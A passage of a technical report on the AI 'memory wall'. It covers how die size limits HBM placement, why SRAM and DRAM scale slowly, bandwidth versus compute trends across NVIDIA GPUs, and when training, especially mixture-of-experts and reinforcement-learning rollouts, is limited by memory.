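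The fixed size of the lithography exposure limits conventional dies to 858 square mm. Lower yield makes large dies more expensive, but spare cores keep dies near this limit affordable. Wafer-scale processors, which join the exposure fields of an entire wafer into one chip, also rely on spare cores.

### How the edge of the die limits HBM

Limiting a die's area also limits the length of its edges, where HBM has to sit. Each HBM3E stack connects to the processor through more than a thousand wires, which must be short to reduce delay and energy use, so the stack has to be right beside the die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that HBM can occupy only two of the four edges, because the other two carry the connections that leave the package.

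The arithmetic a die can do grows with its area, but the number of HBM connections grows only with its perimeter. A square die with sides of length *L* has an area of *L*² and a perimeter of 4*L*, so doubling *L* gives four times the room for arithmetic units but only twice the room for HBM. With the same type of HBM stack, the balance point, in FLOP per byte, doubles. A larger die would have more memory in total but less bandwidth for each operation.

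The same mismatch appears when the die stays the same size and its transistors shrink. A full-field die has a perimeter of 118 mm in any manufacturing process. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, cite figures from the chip designer MediaTek showing that logic takes up 40% less area in TSMC's 2 nm process than in its 5 nm process. About 1.7 times as much logic therefore fits on a die with the same perimeter.

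The two long edges of the die have room for an estimated six memory stacks. Before HBM4, a stack from SK hynix measured about 10 by 11 mm, according to ServeTheHome. Three stacks with their 10 mm sides against the die take up 30 mm of a 33 mm edge and leave 3 mm for gaps. The H100 matches this estimate, since HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists five active stacks and one dummy around a single die.

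Adding a second die less than doubles the number of HBM positions, because each die gives up one edge to the link with its neighbour. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes Blackwell as having four stacks per die, two on each of two opposite edges. NVIDIA therefore doubled the silicon but increased the number of positions only from six to eight. Rubin's 288 GB also corresponds to eight stacks of 36 GB each.

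Other layouts can fit more HBM stacks. AMD's MI450 appears to have 12 HBM4 stacks, six around each of two large base dies, with some of the other connections on two separate dies. That is probably close to the maximum for this arrangement, because HBM4 stacks are larger than earlier ones, at up to 12.8 by 11 mm. Three placed with their 11 mm sides against the die would fill its 33 mm edge.

HBM also takes up area on the processor die, because each stack needs its own interface circuit there. Tom's Hardware puts the interface at 11 square mm for HBM3E and 15 square mm for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Six HBM3E interfaces would occupy 66 square mm, or 8% of a die the size of the H100's. The HBM4E interface carries 2.5 times the bandwidth in 1.4 times the area, so faster stacks can provide more bandwidth along a die edge of fixed length.

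### Why more SRAM is not the answer

SRAM needs no die edge because it sits among the cores, but it takes up a lot of area. TSMC's *Memory* gives a density of 38.1 megabits per square mm for its 2 nm process. A full-field die containing only SRAM would hold about 4 GB, compared with the 288 GB of HBM in one Rubin package. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer state would fill about 6,300 such dies, leaving no room on them for arithmetic units.

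On a real die, every square millimetre of SRAM takes space from arithmetic units or other circuits. One gigabyte would occupy about 210 square millimetres, a quarter of the full field. It would reduce traffic to HBM, because the cores could hold larger blocks of each matrix and reuse them more. But the returns diminish, because a square block with *b* rows contains *b*² numbers, and a matrix product can use each of them about *b* times. Doubling the reuse therefore takes four times the SRAM.

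New manufacturing processes used to ease this trade-off by shrinking SRAM along with everything else, but SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's densest SRAM cell, which stores one bit, occupied 0.021 square micrometres in the 5 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell was the same size in the main version of the 3 nm process, and TSMC gives the same figure for 2 nm. Lammers reports that the density of whole SRAM blocks still improved, from 32 megabits per square millimetre in the 5 nm generation to 38.1 at 2 nm. Because the cell did not shrink, this gain must come from the circuits around it.

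Faster types of SRAM cell have also shrunk much less than logic. Ahmad and colleagues cite MediaTek figures showing that, between the 5 nm and 2 nm processes, one common six-transistor design shrank by 2% and an eight-transistor design by 18%, while logic shrank by 40%.

The same amount of SRAM takes up a growing share of the die in newer manufacturing processes. WikiChip Fuse calculated this for a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM would occupy 17.6% of the area in TSMC's 16 nm process, 22.5% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm. A designer who keeps the ratio of SRAM to arithmetic constant therefore has to give SRAM a larger share of the die with each generation, and the die cannot grow.

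## Why does memory bandwidth grow more slowly than computing speed?

Designers raise computing speed by fitting more arithmetic units on each die, using smaller transistors and simpler number formats. Memory bandwidth is harder to raise because it depends on DRAM cells that have barely become faster, the number of wires leaving the memory and the energy needed to move each bit. By published estimates, computing speed triples every two years while bandwidth less than doubles. Much of that difference comes from the switch to lower-precision numbers. At a fixed precision of 16 bits, computing speed and bandwidth have grown at nearly the same rate on NVIDIA's GPUs since 2017.

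### How an HBM stack works

DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor. To read data, the memory connects a whole row of capacitors to shared wires, where amplifiers detect the faint change in voltage, and then sends out the requested part of the row. This takes tens of nanoseconds, only slightly less than it did decades ago. Manufacturers therefore raise bandwidth by reading more cells at once and sending the bits out over more or faster wires.

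An HBM stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias carry signals through the dies, and tiny metal bumps join each die to the next. The base die collects data from all the layers and sends it to the processor through an interposer, a thin wiring layer under the stack and the processor that has room for thousands of short, fine connections.

The bandwidth of a stack follows from the number of data wires and the speed of each one:

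bandwidth in bytes per second = data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

HBM4 has 2,048 data wires at 8 Gbit/s each, which gives 2,048 GB/s. A standard DDR5 server memory module has 64 data wires at 6.4 Gbit/s each, which gives 51 GB/s. The wires are similar in speed, but HBM4 has 32 times as many.

Short wires also save energy. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that delivers 1,638 GB/s and 12 watts for the DDR5 module. That works out at about 3 picojoules per bit for HBM4 and 29 for DDR5.

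JEDEC, the industry's standards body, sets the basic specification of each generation. Ma and Patterson list these maximum values:

| Generation | Year | Data wires | Speed per wire (Gbit/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | DRAM dies | Capacity (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
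| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

Bandwidth per HBM stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5-fold every two years. For the first ten years, all of the increase came from faster wires. HBM4 doubled the number of wires, but its standard speed per wire is lower than that of the fastest HBM3E. Capacity also rose 16-fold, because stacks now hold four times as many dies and each die holds four times as much. Reading a full stack therefore still takes about 34 milliseconds, as it did in 2013.

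Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory business, said in an interview that Micron's HBM4 meets every JEDEC requirement but runs faster than the standard requires because customers asked for more speed (半导体行业观察, *美光高管对存储的最新研判*, 2026). He added that each generation is more complex to manufacture and takes longer to produce.

### What holds bandwidth back

DRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. A cell's capacitor has to hold enough charge for the amplifiers to detect, so manufacturers can't simply make it smaller, and they have already turned it into a tall, narrow column to save area. Ma and Patterson note that the largest DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years. The next quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will take more than ten years.

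Reading more cells at once requires more amplifiers and internal wiring. Cells aren't shrinking quickly enough to make room for these circuits, so higher bandwidth takes more silicon. HBM now uses three times as much silicon as DDR5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). 财联社's *美光研究员警告：内存墙依然存在 HBM无法跟上计算速度的提升* (2026), a Chinese report on the same talk by Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni, gives the comparison as wafers for the same capacity. Sreeramaneni also said that memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies and eight 12-die HBM4 stacks. The die sizes support this figure. At up to 141 square mm each, the 96 DRAM dies total about 13,500 square mm, compared with 1,600 for two GPU dies of Rubin's size.

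Power also limits bandwidth. At 3 picojoules per bit, reading at Rubin's full 19.2 TB/s would take about 470 watts, more than the 300-watt rating of NVIDIA's entire V100 GPU from 2017. This is a rough estimate, since Ma and Patterson's energy figure is for slower HBM4. But doubling the bandwidth doubles the power unless each bit takes less energy to move.

Most of this power turns into heat far from the cooling. 财联社 reports that the bottom of an HBM stack produces the most heat while the cooling sits on top, so the heat has to pass through every die in between. Faster wires add heat at the bottom, and extra dies make the path longer. Hot DRAM also loses its charge sooner, so its cells need refreshing more often, which leaves less time for reads.

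Future HBM stacks could grow from 16 dies to 20 or more, according to 황 (2026), in *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM" [핫칩스 2026]*. In the same talk, Micron cited Meta's report that HBM problems caused 17% of unplanned interruptions while training Llama 3. That figure includes every kind of HBM fault, so it doesn't show how many of the interruptions were caused by heat.

Tall stacks are also difficult to assemble. Manufacturers keep their real yields secret, but suppose that each die has a 99% chance of joining the stack without a fault. Then 89% of 12-die stacks would work, 85% of 16-die stacks and 82% of 20-die stacks. A bad joint near the end can waste all the good dies below it. The dies also have to become thinner as their number grows, because the stack should be no taller than the processor beside it. A stack about 0.8 mm tall with 16 DRAM dies and a base die has less than 0.05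 mm for each layer, including the joint.

Micron proposes joining the dies directly, without bumps, as a remedy. 황 reports that this would shorten the gap between dies, allow more data through and help heat escape, but it would also be a new and demanding manufacturing step. Such difficulties help explain why HBM bandwidth became 35% more expensive per GB/s between 2023 and 2025, by Ma and Patterson's estimate, while bandwidth from ordinary DRAM became cheaper.

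Adding more stacks avoids some of these problems, but the length of the die's edges limits how many fit beside the processor.

### Vera Rubin's reduced targets

NVIDIA had to lower its bandwidth targets for Rubin in October 2026, as the first production systems were reaching customers. It cut the GPU's HBM4 bandwidth by 13%, from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the speed per wire as 10.75 Gbit/s before the change and 9.375 Gbit/s after it. The lower speed is still 17% above the JEDEC standard.

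NVIDIA also cut the bandwidth of NVLink, its link between the GPUs in a rack, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU. The connection to the outside network became slightly faster, going from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s. Total memory bandwidth for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack with 72 GPUs, fell from 1,580 to 1,400 TB/s. The rack's memory capacity and computing speed stayed the same, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

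The memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 fell further, by 26% from 176 to 130 TB/s, and its capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 TB. These numbers would fit GPUs with seven working HBM stacks instead of eight, because seven stacks provide 252 GB and 16.8 TB/s per GPU, or about 2 TB and 134 TB/s for eight GPUs. NVIDIA may be using packages with one faulty stack that it would otherwise have to discard, but this is a guess from the arithmetic.

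NVIDIA said that the earlier numbers were preliminary design targets and that the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production (TecStudio, *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin*, 2026). It also said that outside testers had always used the production specifications, so their published results still stand. This does not explain why the production numbers are lower. If HBM4 could not reach 10.75 Gbit/s, or too little of it could, that could explain the lower memory bandwidth but not the slower NVLink.

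Even after the cut, Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor. The original target would have made it 2.75 times.

### Estimates of the gap

The most widely cited growth rates come from Gholami and colleagues, who fitted trends to about 20 years of server hardware. Every two years, peak computing speed grew 3.0-fold, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between processors 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, computing speed grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Sreeramaneni of Micron reported that computing speed was growing about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold. Micron sells HBM and benefits when customers worry about bandwidth, but its figures are close to those from Gholami's academic team.

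A change in arithmetic complicates the 20-year comparison. The series starts with a general-purpose processor of the 1990s and ends with AI accelerators. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers with a more than tenfold increase in computing speed. If their 60,000-fold increase includes that step, removing a factor of ten leaves a 6,000-fold increase, or 2.4-fold every two years.

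Ma and Patterson avoid this problem by comparing speeds for 64-bit numbers. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, or 2.4-fold every two years, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold, or 1.8-fold every two years. Bandwidth therefore grew more slowly even at fixed precision. Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening, but for 64-bit arithmetic it has since narrowed. NVIDIA lists 33 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s for Rubin, about half of the H100's peak, because the company now devotes more of the die to the smaller number formats that AI uses.

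### The gap on successive accelerators

The table below compares these estimates with NVIDIA's published specifications for the data-centre GPUs it has sold since 2017. All speeds are "dense", meaning that they do not assume the GPU can skip zeros. NVIDIA often advertises higher "sparse" speeds, such as 50 PFLOP/s (quadrillion FLOP/s) for Rubin instead of 35. The lowest precision is the smallest floating-point format that the GPU's matrix units support.

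| GPU | Year | HBM capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | FLOP per byte at 16 bits | Speed at lowest precision (PFLOP/s) | FLOP per byte at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 139 | 0.125 (16-bit) | 139 |
| A100, 80 GB version | 2020 | 80 | 2.04 | 0.312 | 153 | 0.312 (16-bit) | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.989 | 295 | 1.98 (8-bit) | 591 |
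| Blackwell, in GB200 | 2024 | 186 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 313 | 10 (4-bit) | 1,250 |
| Blackwell Ultra, in GB300 | 2025 | 288 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 313 | 15 (4-bit) | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 208 | 35 (4-bit) | 1,823 |

At 16-bit precision, the balance point (peak speed divided by memory bandwidth) rose from 139 FLOP per byte to 313, then fell to 208. Over the nine years, 16-bit speed grew 32-fold and bandwidth grew 21-fold, so the balance point grew only 1.5-fold. At each GPU's lowest precision, speed grew 280-fold and the balance point grew 13-fold.

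Lower precision therefore accounts for a factor of 8.75 out of 13, or about five-sixths of the increase on a logarithmic scale. It has this effect because a simpler format shrinks the arithmetic circuits more than it shrinks the data. A multiplier combines every significant digit of one number with every significant digit of the other. The common 16-bit format has 8 significant binary digits, so the multiplier handles 64 pairs. A typical 8-bit format has 4 digits, or 16 pairs, and the 4-bit format has 2 digits, or 4 pairs. Going from 16 bits to 4 therefore cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 16 but the size of the data by only a factor of 4.

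Starting from the V100 affects this result. Its predecessor, the P100 of 2016, had a 16-bit balance point of only 29 FLOP per byte. The V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply small matrices as a unit and use each loaded number several times. They raised 16-bit speed about sixfold in one generation, while bandwidth rose by less than a quarter. Measured from the P100, the 16-bit balance point has risen sevenfold, and lower precision explains only about half of the total increase. So the gap widened mainly because of the introduction of tensor cores in 2017 and the move to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers since 2022.

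By Google's specifications, the 16-bit balance point of its accelerators also rose, from about 229 FLOP per byte on the TPU v4 of 2021 to 313 on Ironwood, released in 2025. In 8-bit floating point, which the TPU v4 did not support, Ironwood's balance point is about 625.

### What smaller numbers do to the traffic

FLOP per byte exaggerates the gap when chips use fewer bits per number, because each byte then holds more numbers. NVIDIA's 4-bit format uses 4.5 bits per number, so a byte holds 3.6 times as many numbers as it does at 16 bits. A V100 could do 278 FLOP at 16 bits for every number it read from HBM, and a Rubin can do about 1,025 at 4 bits. Measured per number, the gap has grown by a factor of 3.7 since 2017, compared with 13 when measured per byte.

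The true figure for training is in between, because only part of the data shrinks. Master weights and optimizer state, for example, stay at higher precision, so moving them takes as many bytes as before.

This table puts the growth rates side by side, as multiples per two years:

| Estimate | Period | Computing speed | Memory bandwidth | Links between processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | about 20 years | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
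| Micron | not stated | about 3 | less than 2 | – |
| Ma and Patterson, 64-bit | 2012–2022 | 2.4 | 1.8 | – |
| V100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 2017–2026 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| V100 to Rubin, lowest precision | 2017–2026 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Micron's figure of threefold growth in computing speed matches NVIDIA's GPUs only if it includes the gains from lower numerical precision. Its figure for memory bandwidth best matches a single memory stack, whose bandwidth grew 1.7-fold every two years between the V100 and Rubin. Bandwidth per GPU grew faster because NVIDIA also increased the number of stacks from four to eight.

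Past growth rates are a poor guide to the next ten years because computing speed and bandwidth each face limits, with opposite effects on the gap between them. Number formats can hardly shrink much below 4 bits, so the largest recent source of the gap is nearly exhausted. From Blackwell Ultra to Rubin, bandwidth and 4-bit speed already grew at about the same rate, 2.4-fold and 2.3-fold. But that bandwidth increase relied on HBM4 doubling the number of wires, after an earlier doubling in the number of stacks. If manufacturers cannot keep adding wires and stacks, bandwidth growth will again depend on faster wires, and Rubin has just missed its target for wire speed.

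## When does training wait for memory instead of arithmetic?

Slow growth in bandwidth holds back training only if training needs more bandwidth. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. These reuse each number so many times that arithmetic, not memory, limits their speed. One could therefore object that the memory wall is a problem for inference, which means running a finished model, but not for training. Much of the evidence for the wall fits this objection, because Gholami and colleagues and Patel and Singh both take their detailed examples from inference.

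The objection is mostly right about pretraining dense models with current software. It is weaker for mixture-of-experts models with many small experts, and it does not hold for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model spends much of the time generating text.

### A test for matrix multiplications

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, work out how large a matrix multiplication has to be to keep an accelerator busy. Suppose it multiplies a matrix with *M* rows and *K* columns by one with *K* rows and *N* columns. The result has *M* × *N* entries, and each takes *K* multiply-accumulates (MACs). One MAC is two FLOP. The whole job therefore takes *MNK* MACs. If the cores fetch every number from HBM only once, they read *MK* + *KN* numbers and write *MN*. With one byte per number,

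MACs per byte = *MNK* ÷ (*MK* + *KN* + *MN*) = 1 ÷ (1/*M* + 1/*N* + 1/*K*)

At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ MACs and move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so its balance point is about 299 MACs per byte. For a square multiplication with sides of length *n*, the formula gives *n*/3 MACs per byte, so the sides have to be about 896 long to reach that point.

Engineers plot attainable speed against arithmetic intensity as a "roofline", which climbs in proportion to intensity up to the balance point and then stays flat at the accelerator's peak speed. On an H100, multiplying two 90-by-90 matrices does 30 MACs per byte and can reach only a tenth of the peak. Multiplying two 9,000-by-9,000 matrices does 3,000 MACs per byte, so faster memory would not speed it up.

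In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin has to perform at least 456 MACs per byte of memory traffic to avoid waiting for memory. Multiplying two square matrices reaches that ratio when their sides are about 1,367, if the result is also written in 8 bits. The required side length has grown by half since the H100 because arithmetic throughput has grown even faster than bandwidth, which rose almost sixfold. If the result is written in 16 bits, the sides have to be about 1,820 for 8-bit inputs and 2,850 for 4-bit inputs.

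The matrices in a language model are rarely square. In GPT-3, a typical feed-forward weight matrix measures 12,288 by 49,152, and the third dimension of the multiplication is the number of tokens that the accelerator processes together. The shortest dimension affects the result most because the formula adds up reciprocals. With one sequence of 2,048 tokens, the multiplication does about 1,700 MACs per byte at 8 bits, nearly four times Rubin's balance point. It would fall below that point only with fewer than 480 tokens. For each multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two with the same three dimensions in a different order, so their intensity is the same. Pretraining easily supplies thousands of tokens at a time, so the objection is strong.

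### Steps that do little arithmetic

Most other steps in training are far below the balance point. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one FLOP for every six bytes moved. Such steps run on a GPU's general arithmetic units, which are much slower than its matrix units. NVIDIA lists 130 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin's 32-bit arithmetic, or about 7 FLOP for every byte its HBM can move, and the addition needs only one-fortieth of that. Normalization, which rescales the numbers representing each token to a standard range, does a few operations per number, so it also waits for memory.

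An operation with low arithmetic intensity takes little time if it moves little data. For example, the weight update happens only once per training step. A GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 system needs 72 milliseconds to read and rewrite its entire 288 GB of memory, so the update can't take much longer than that. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for training DeepSeek-V3 on this system, which is roughly 5,500 tokens a second. At that speed, a training step of 16 million tokens on 256 GPUs would last about 11 seconds, and the update would take less than 1% of that time.

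Every layer applies normalization and element-wise steps (those that treat each number separately) to every token, and these steps used to take a large share of training time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled one layer of BERT-large, a 2018 language model, on a V100 GPU. Matrix multiplications accounted for 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61.0% of the run time. Normalization steps, including the softmax in attention, accounted for 0.17% of the FLOP and 25.5% of the time, and element-wise steps for 0.03% and 13.5%. Even infinitely fast matrix units would have made this layer only about 2.6 times as fast.

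Inefficient software accounted for part of that time. By combining steps and arranging data better, Ivanov and colleagues made the layer at least 1.3 times as fast as in general-purpose frameworks. Their version was only 8% faster than DeepSpeed, which engineers had already tuned by hand for BERT.

BERT-large was also narrow, representing each token with 1,024 numbers compared with GPT-3's 12,288. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that element-wise work per token grows in proportion to a model's width, while matrix work grows with the square of the width. If sequence length, hardware and software stayed the same, the 39% of time that BERT-large spent outside matrix multiplications would shrink to about 5% at GPT-3's width.

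More recent measurements suggest that 5% is too optimistic. According to the Megatron Core report, matrix multiplications take about 70% of the run time for Llama-405B, a dense model that is even wider than GPT-3. Matrix units have become faster since the V100, which increases the share of time spent on the remaining steps. Part of the remaining 30% is the fixed time the host processor takes to start each operation, rather than time spent waiting for memory.

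### Fused kernels and attention

A kernel is a program that a GPU runs as one unit. It loads data from HBM, computes with it and writes the result back. If three element-wise steps run as separate kernels, the data makes three round trips. A fused kernel does all three steps in one trip and keeps intermediate results in registers or SRAM. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) notes that ordinary fusion saves less in training, because the GPU still has to write many intermediate results to HBM for the backward pass.

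Attention was the most important case. A standard implementation writes the scores for all pairs of tokens to HBM, then reads them back to apply softmax, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It then writes these weights to HBM and reads them back for the final multiplication.

Softmax makes fusion difficult because each weight is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and long rows don't fit in SRAM. FlashAttention processes each row in blocks, keeping the largest score so far, *m*, and the running sum of exp(score − *m*). When a later block contains a larger score, the kernel multiplies the sum and the partial output by exp(old *m* − new *m*). After the last block, it divides the output by the sum. This gives the same answer as standard attention without writing the scores to HBM.

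Dao and colleagues tested the method on an A100 GPU with a medium-sized version of GPT-2. HBM traffic for attention fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and run time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although recomputing the scores in the backward pass added 13% more FLOP. Memory traffic had clearly been limiting the speed, but it no longer was afterwards, because an A100 can move 4.4 GB in two to three milliseconds, less than half the new run time.

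The speedup for whole training runs depended on how good the earlier software was. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with standard implementations, but BERT-large trained only 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The BERT run used short sequences of 512 tokens, where attention takes up less of the work.

On Blackwell GPUs, the bottleneck in attention has moved from HBM onto the processor die. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) counted the clock cycles that a B200 core needs for one block of attention. In the forward pass, the matrix arithmetic and the exponentials for softmax each take 1,024 cycles, and reading SRAM takes 768. In the backward pass, SRAM traffic takes 3,328 cycles and matrix arithmetic takes 2,560. The B200's cores do matrix arithmetic twice as fast as the H100's, but they have the same SRAM bandwidth and compute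 exponentials at the same speed.

Zadouri and colleagues reduced the SRAM traffic to 2,688 cycles by having pairs of cores share data. They also moved 10 to 25% of the exponentials to other arithmetic units. Attention then reached up to 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of the GPU's 16-bit peak. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further 7.3% gain on average, partly from moving normalization work out of the innermost loop, but the forward pass became 1.5% slower for causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. The remaining limits include moving data within the die, which more HBM bandwidth would not speed up.

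Lower precision brings back some HBM traffic, because converting numbers to 8 or 4 bits moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic. Numbers that share a scale factor must lie along the direction in which the multiplication sums its products. *FLAMIA* (2026) explains that each of the six matrices in attention training takes part in two multiplications that sum along different directions. Software therefore usually has to convert each matrix twice, which can take a substantial share of attention time. FLAMIA uses one scale factor for 32 tokens across the full width of a head, so one converted copy works for both multiplications.

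### Small experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the matrix multiplications themselves can fall below the balance point, because the accelerator can reuse an expert's weights only for the tokens that the router sends to it. Guo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *SonicMoE*, give a formula for the forward pass of one expert with 16-bit numbers:

FLOP per byte = 3 ÷ (2/*d* + 2/*n* + 3/*t*)

Here *d* is the model's hidden dimension, *n* is the width of the expert and *t* is the number of tokens that reach it. The table applies the formula to 16,384 tokens in a model with *d* = 4,096. In the designs with experts, each token goes to four experts, so the amount of arithmetic is the same in every row.

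| Feed-forward design | Tokens per expert | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| One dense block, 4,096 wide | 16,384 | 2,587 |
| 32 experts, each 1,024 wide | 2,048 | 768 |
| 256 experts, each 1,024 wide | 256 | 212 |
| 512 experts, each 1,024 wide | 128 | 116 |

With 256 experts, an H100 could reach at most 72% of its 16-bit peak, while Rubin would be almost exactly at its balance point. With 8-bit numbers, the intensity doubles to 424 FLOP per byte, but Rubin's balance point rises to 911, so Rubin could reach less than half of its 8-bit peak. Larger batches would raise the intensity by sending more tokens to each expert, but they need more memory for activations.

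NVIDIA's Megatron Core report describes matrix multiplications with small experts as often limited by memory bandwidth. In NVIDIA's measurements of DeepSeek-V3, matrix multiplications take less than half of the run time. Choosing experts and rearranging tokens adds about 9% to a layer's run time even after optimization. Training large mixture-of-experts models in 8 bits is only 10 to 25% faster, although it at least doubles the peak speed of the matrix units.

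Better software can recover much of the loss. Guo and colleagues wrote kernels that collect each expert's tokens while loading them, and that move data for one block while computing another. With these kernels, 64 H100s trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 billion tokens a day. Earlier software needed 96 H100s to process 225 billion a day, so each GPU processed about 42% more tokens with the new kernels.

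The team also reduced wasted computation, a problem unrelated to bandwidth. GPUs multiply matrices in tiles of, for example, 128 rows, so an expert that receives 130 tokens takes as long as one that receives 256. Adjusting the routing so that each expert receives a whole number of tiles made the expert layers up to 16% faster in very sparse models, without reducing accuracy in tests on small models.

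### Generating text during training

A language model generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. To compare this with processing a whole text at once, Gholami and colleagues ran GPT-2 and BERT on an Intel server processor. GPT-2 and BERT-Base have similar designs and needed about the same number of FLOP for the same sequence length. But GPT-2 moved orders of magnitude more data and took much longer, because it had to read its weights again for every token. They processed only one sequence at a time, which is the worst case, and noted that large batches would change the result. The comparison is also a poor guide to pretraining, where the text already exists and GPT-2 can process all of its tokens together, as BERT does.

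When a model generates many sequences at once, each read of the weights serves all of them. But Patel and Singh point out that every sequence has its own key-value cache, the stored data about earlier tokens that attention needs, so attention remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

The caches also limit how many sequences fit in memory. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 GB, which leaves 148 GB on a Rubin GPU. By Patel and Singh's figures, a sequence of about 4,000 tokens needs a cache of 1.3 GB, so about 110 sequences fit. To generate one more token for each, the GPU has to read its entire memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, while the matrix arithmetic takes less than 4. At 16,000 tokens, only 27 sequences fit, so the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond, but reading the memory still takes 15.

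Developers now also do this kind of work during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the weight update makes successful attempts more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) describes generation as a bottleneck that pretraining does not have. The model changes with every update, so it has to keep generating new attempts.

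Researchers have measured how much of the time generation takes in *History Rhymes* (2025), *SRT* (2026), *SortedRL* (2026), *EfficientRollout* (2026), *BatchGen* (2026) and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026):

| Study | Setting | Share of reinforcement-learning time |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | responses of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| *History Rhymes* | limit of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% |
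| *SRT* | 1.5-billion-parameter model, average of four training methods | 65% |
| *SortedRL* | responses of up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% of computing resources |
| *EfficientRollout* | 7-billion-parameter model, first 20 steps | 58–71%, average 64% |
| *BatchGen* | includes responses of more than 40,000 tokens | 60–80% |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5-billion-parameter model on four A40 GPUs | at least 50% |

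Generation takes at least half of the time in all of these studies, and its share rises with response length. The exact figures may not apply to the largest models, since several of the studies used small ones. Most of these papers also propose ways to speed up generation, which gave the researchers a reason to choose settings where it is slow.

Memory bandwidth accounts for only part of this time. *SortedRL* names it as the main limit on generation speed, but GPUs also sit idle while they wait for a few long responses. In one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, *EfficientRollout* found that 99% of the responses finished within 30 seconds, while the last one took about 123 seconds. In *BatchGen*, eight or fewer sequences were still running for 30 to 80% of the generation time, which left at most one active sequence for every two GPUs.

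Better scheduling can put the idle GPUs to use without extra bandwidth. But the last responses are slow partly because of memory. A GPU with one sequence left still has to read the weights for every token, and faster arithmetic units would hardly shorten that wait.

### How much would faster memory help?

These time shares put a rough upper limit on the gain from faster memory. For the dense Llama model, about 30% of the run time is outside matrix multiplications. If HBM bandwidth limited all of that time, doubling the bandwidth would shorten training by 15%, while doubling the speed of matrix arithmetic would shorten it by up to 35%. The objection therefore holds for dense pretraining, where arithmetic is still the larger limit.

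Memory bandwidth limits reinforcement learning more than arithmetic does. If generation takes 65% of the time and bandwidth limits all of it, doubling the bandwidth would shorten this stage by almost a third, while faster arithmetic would help mainly with the other 35%. The effect on total training time depends on how developers divide accelerator time between the stages of training, and leading laboratories rarely publish that split. If reinforcement learning took half of the time, generation would account for about a third of the total.

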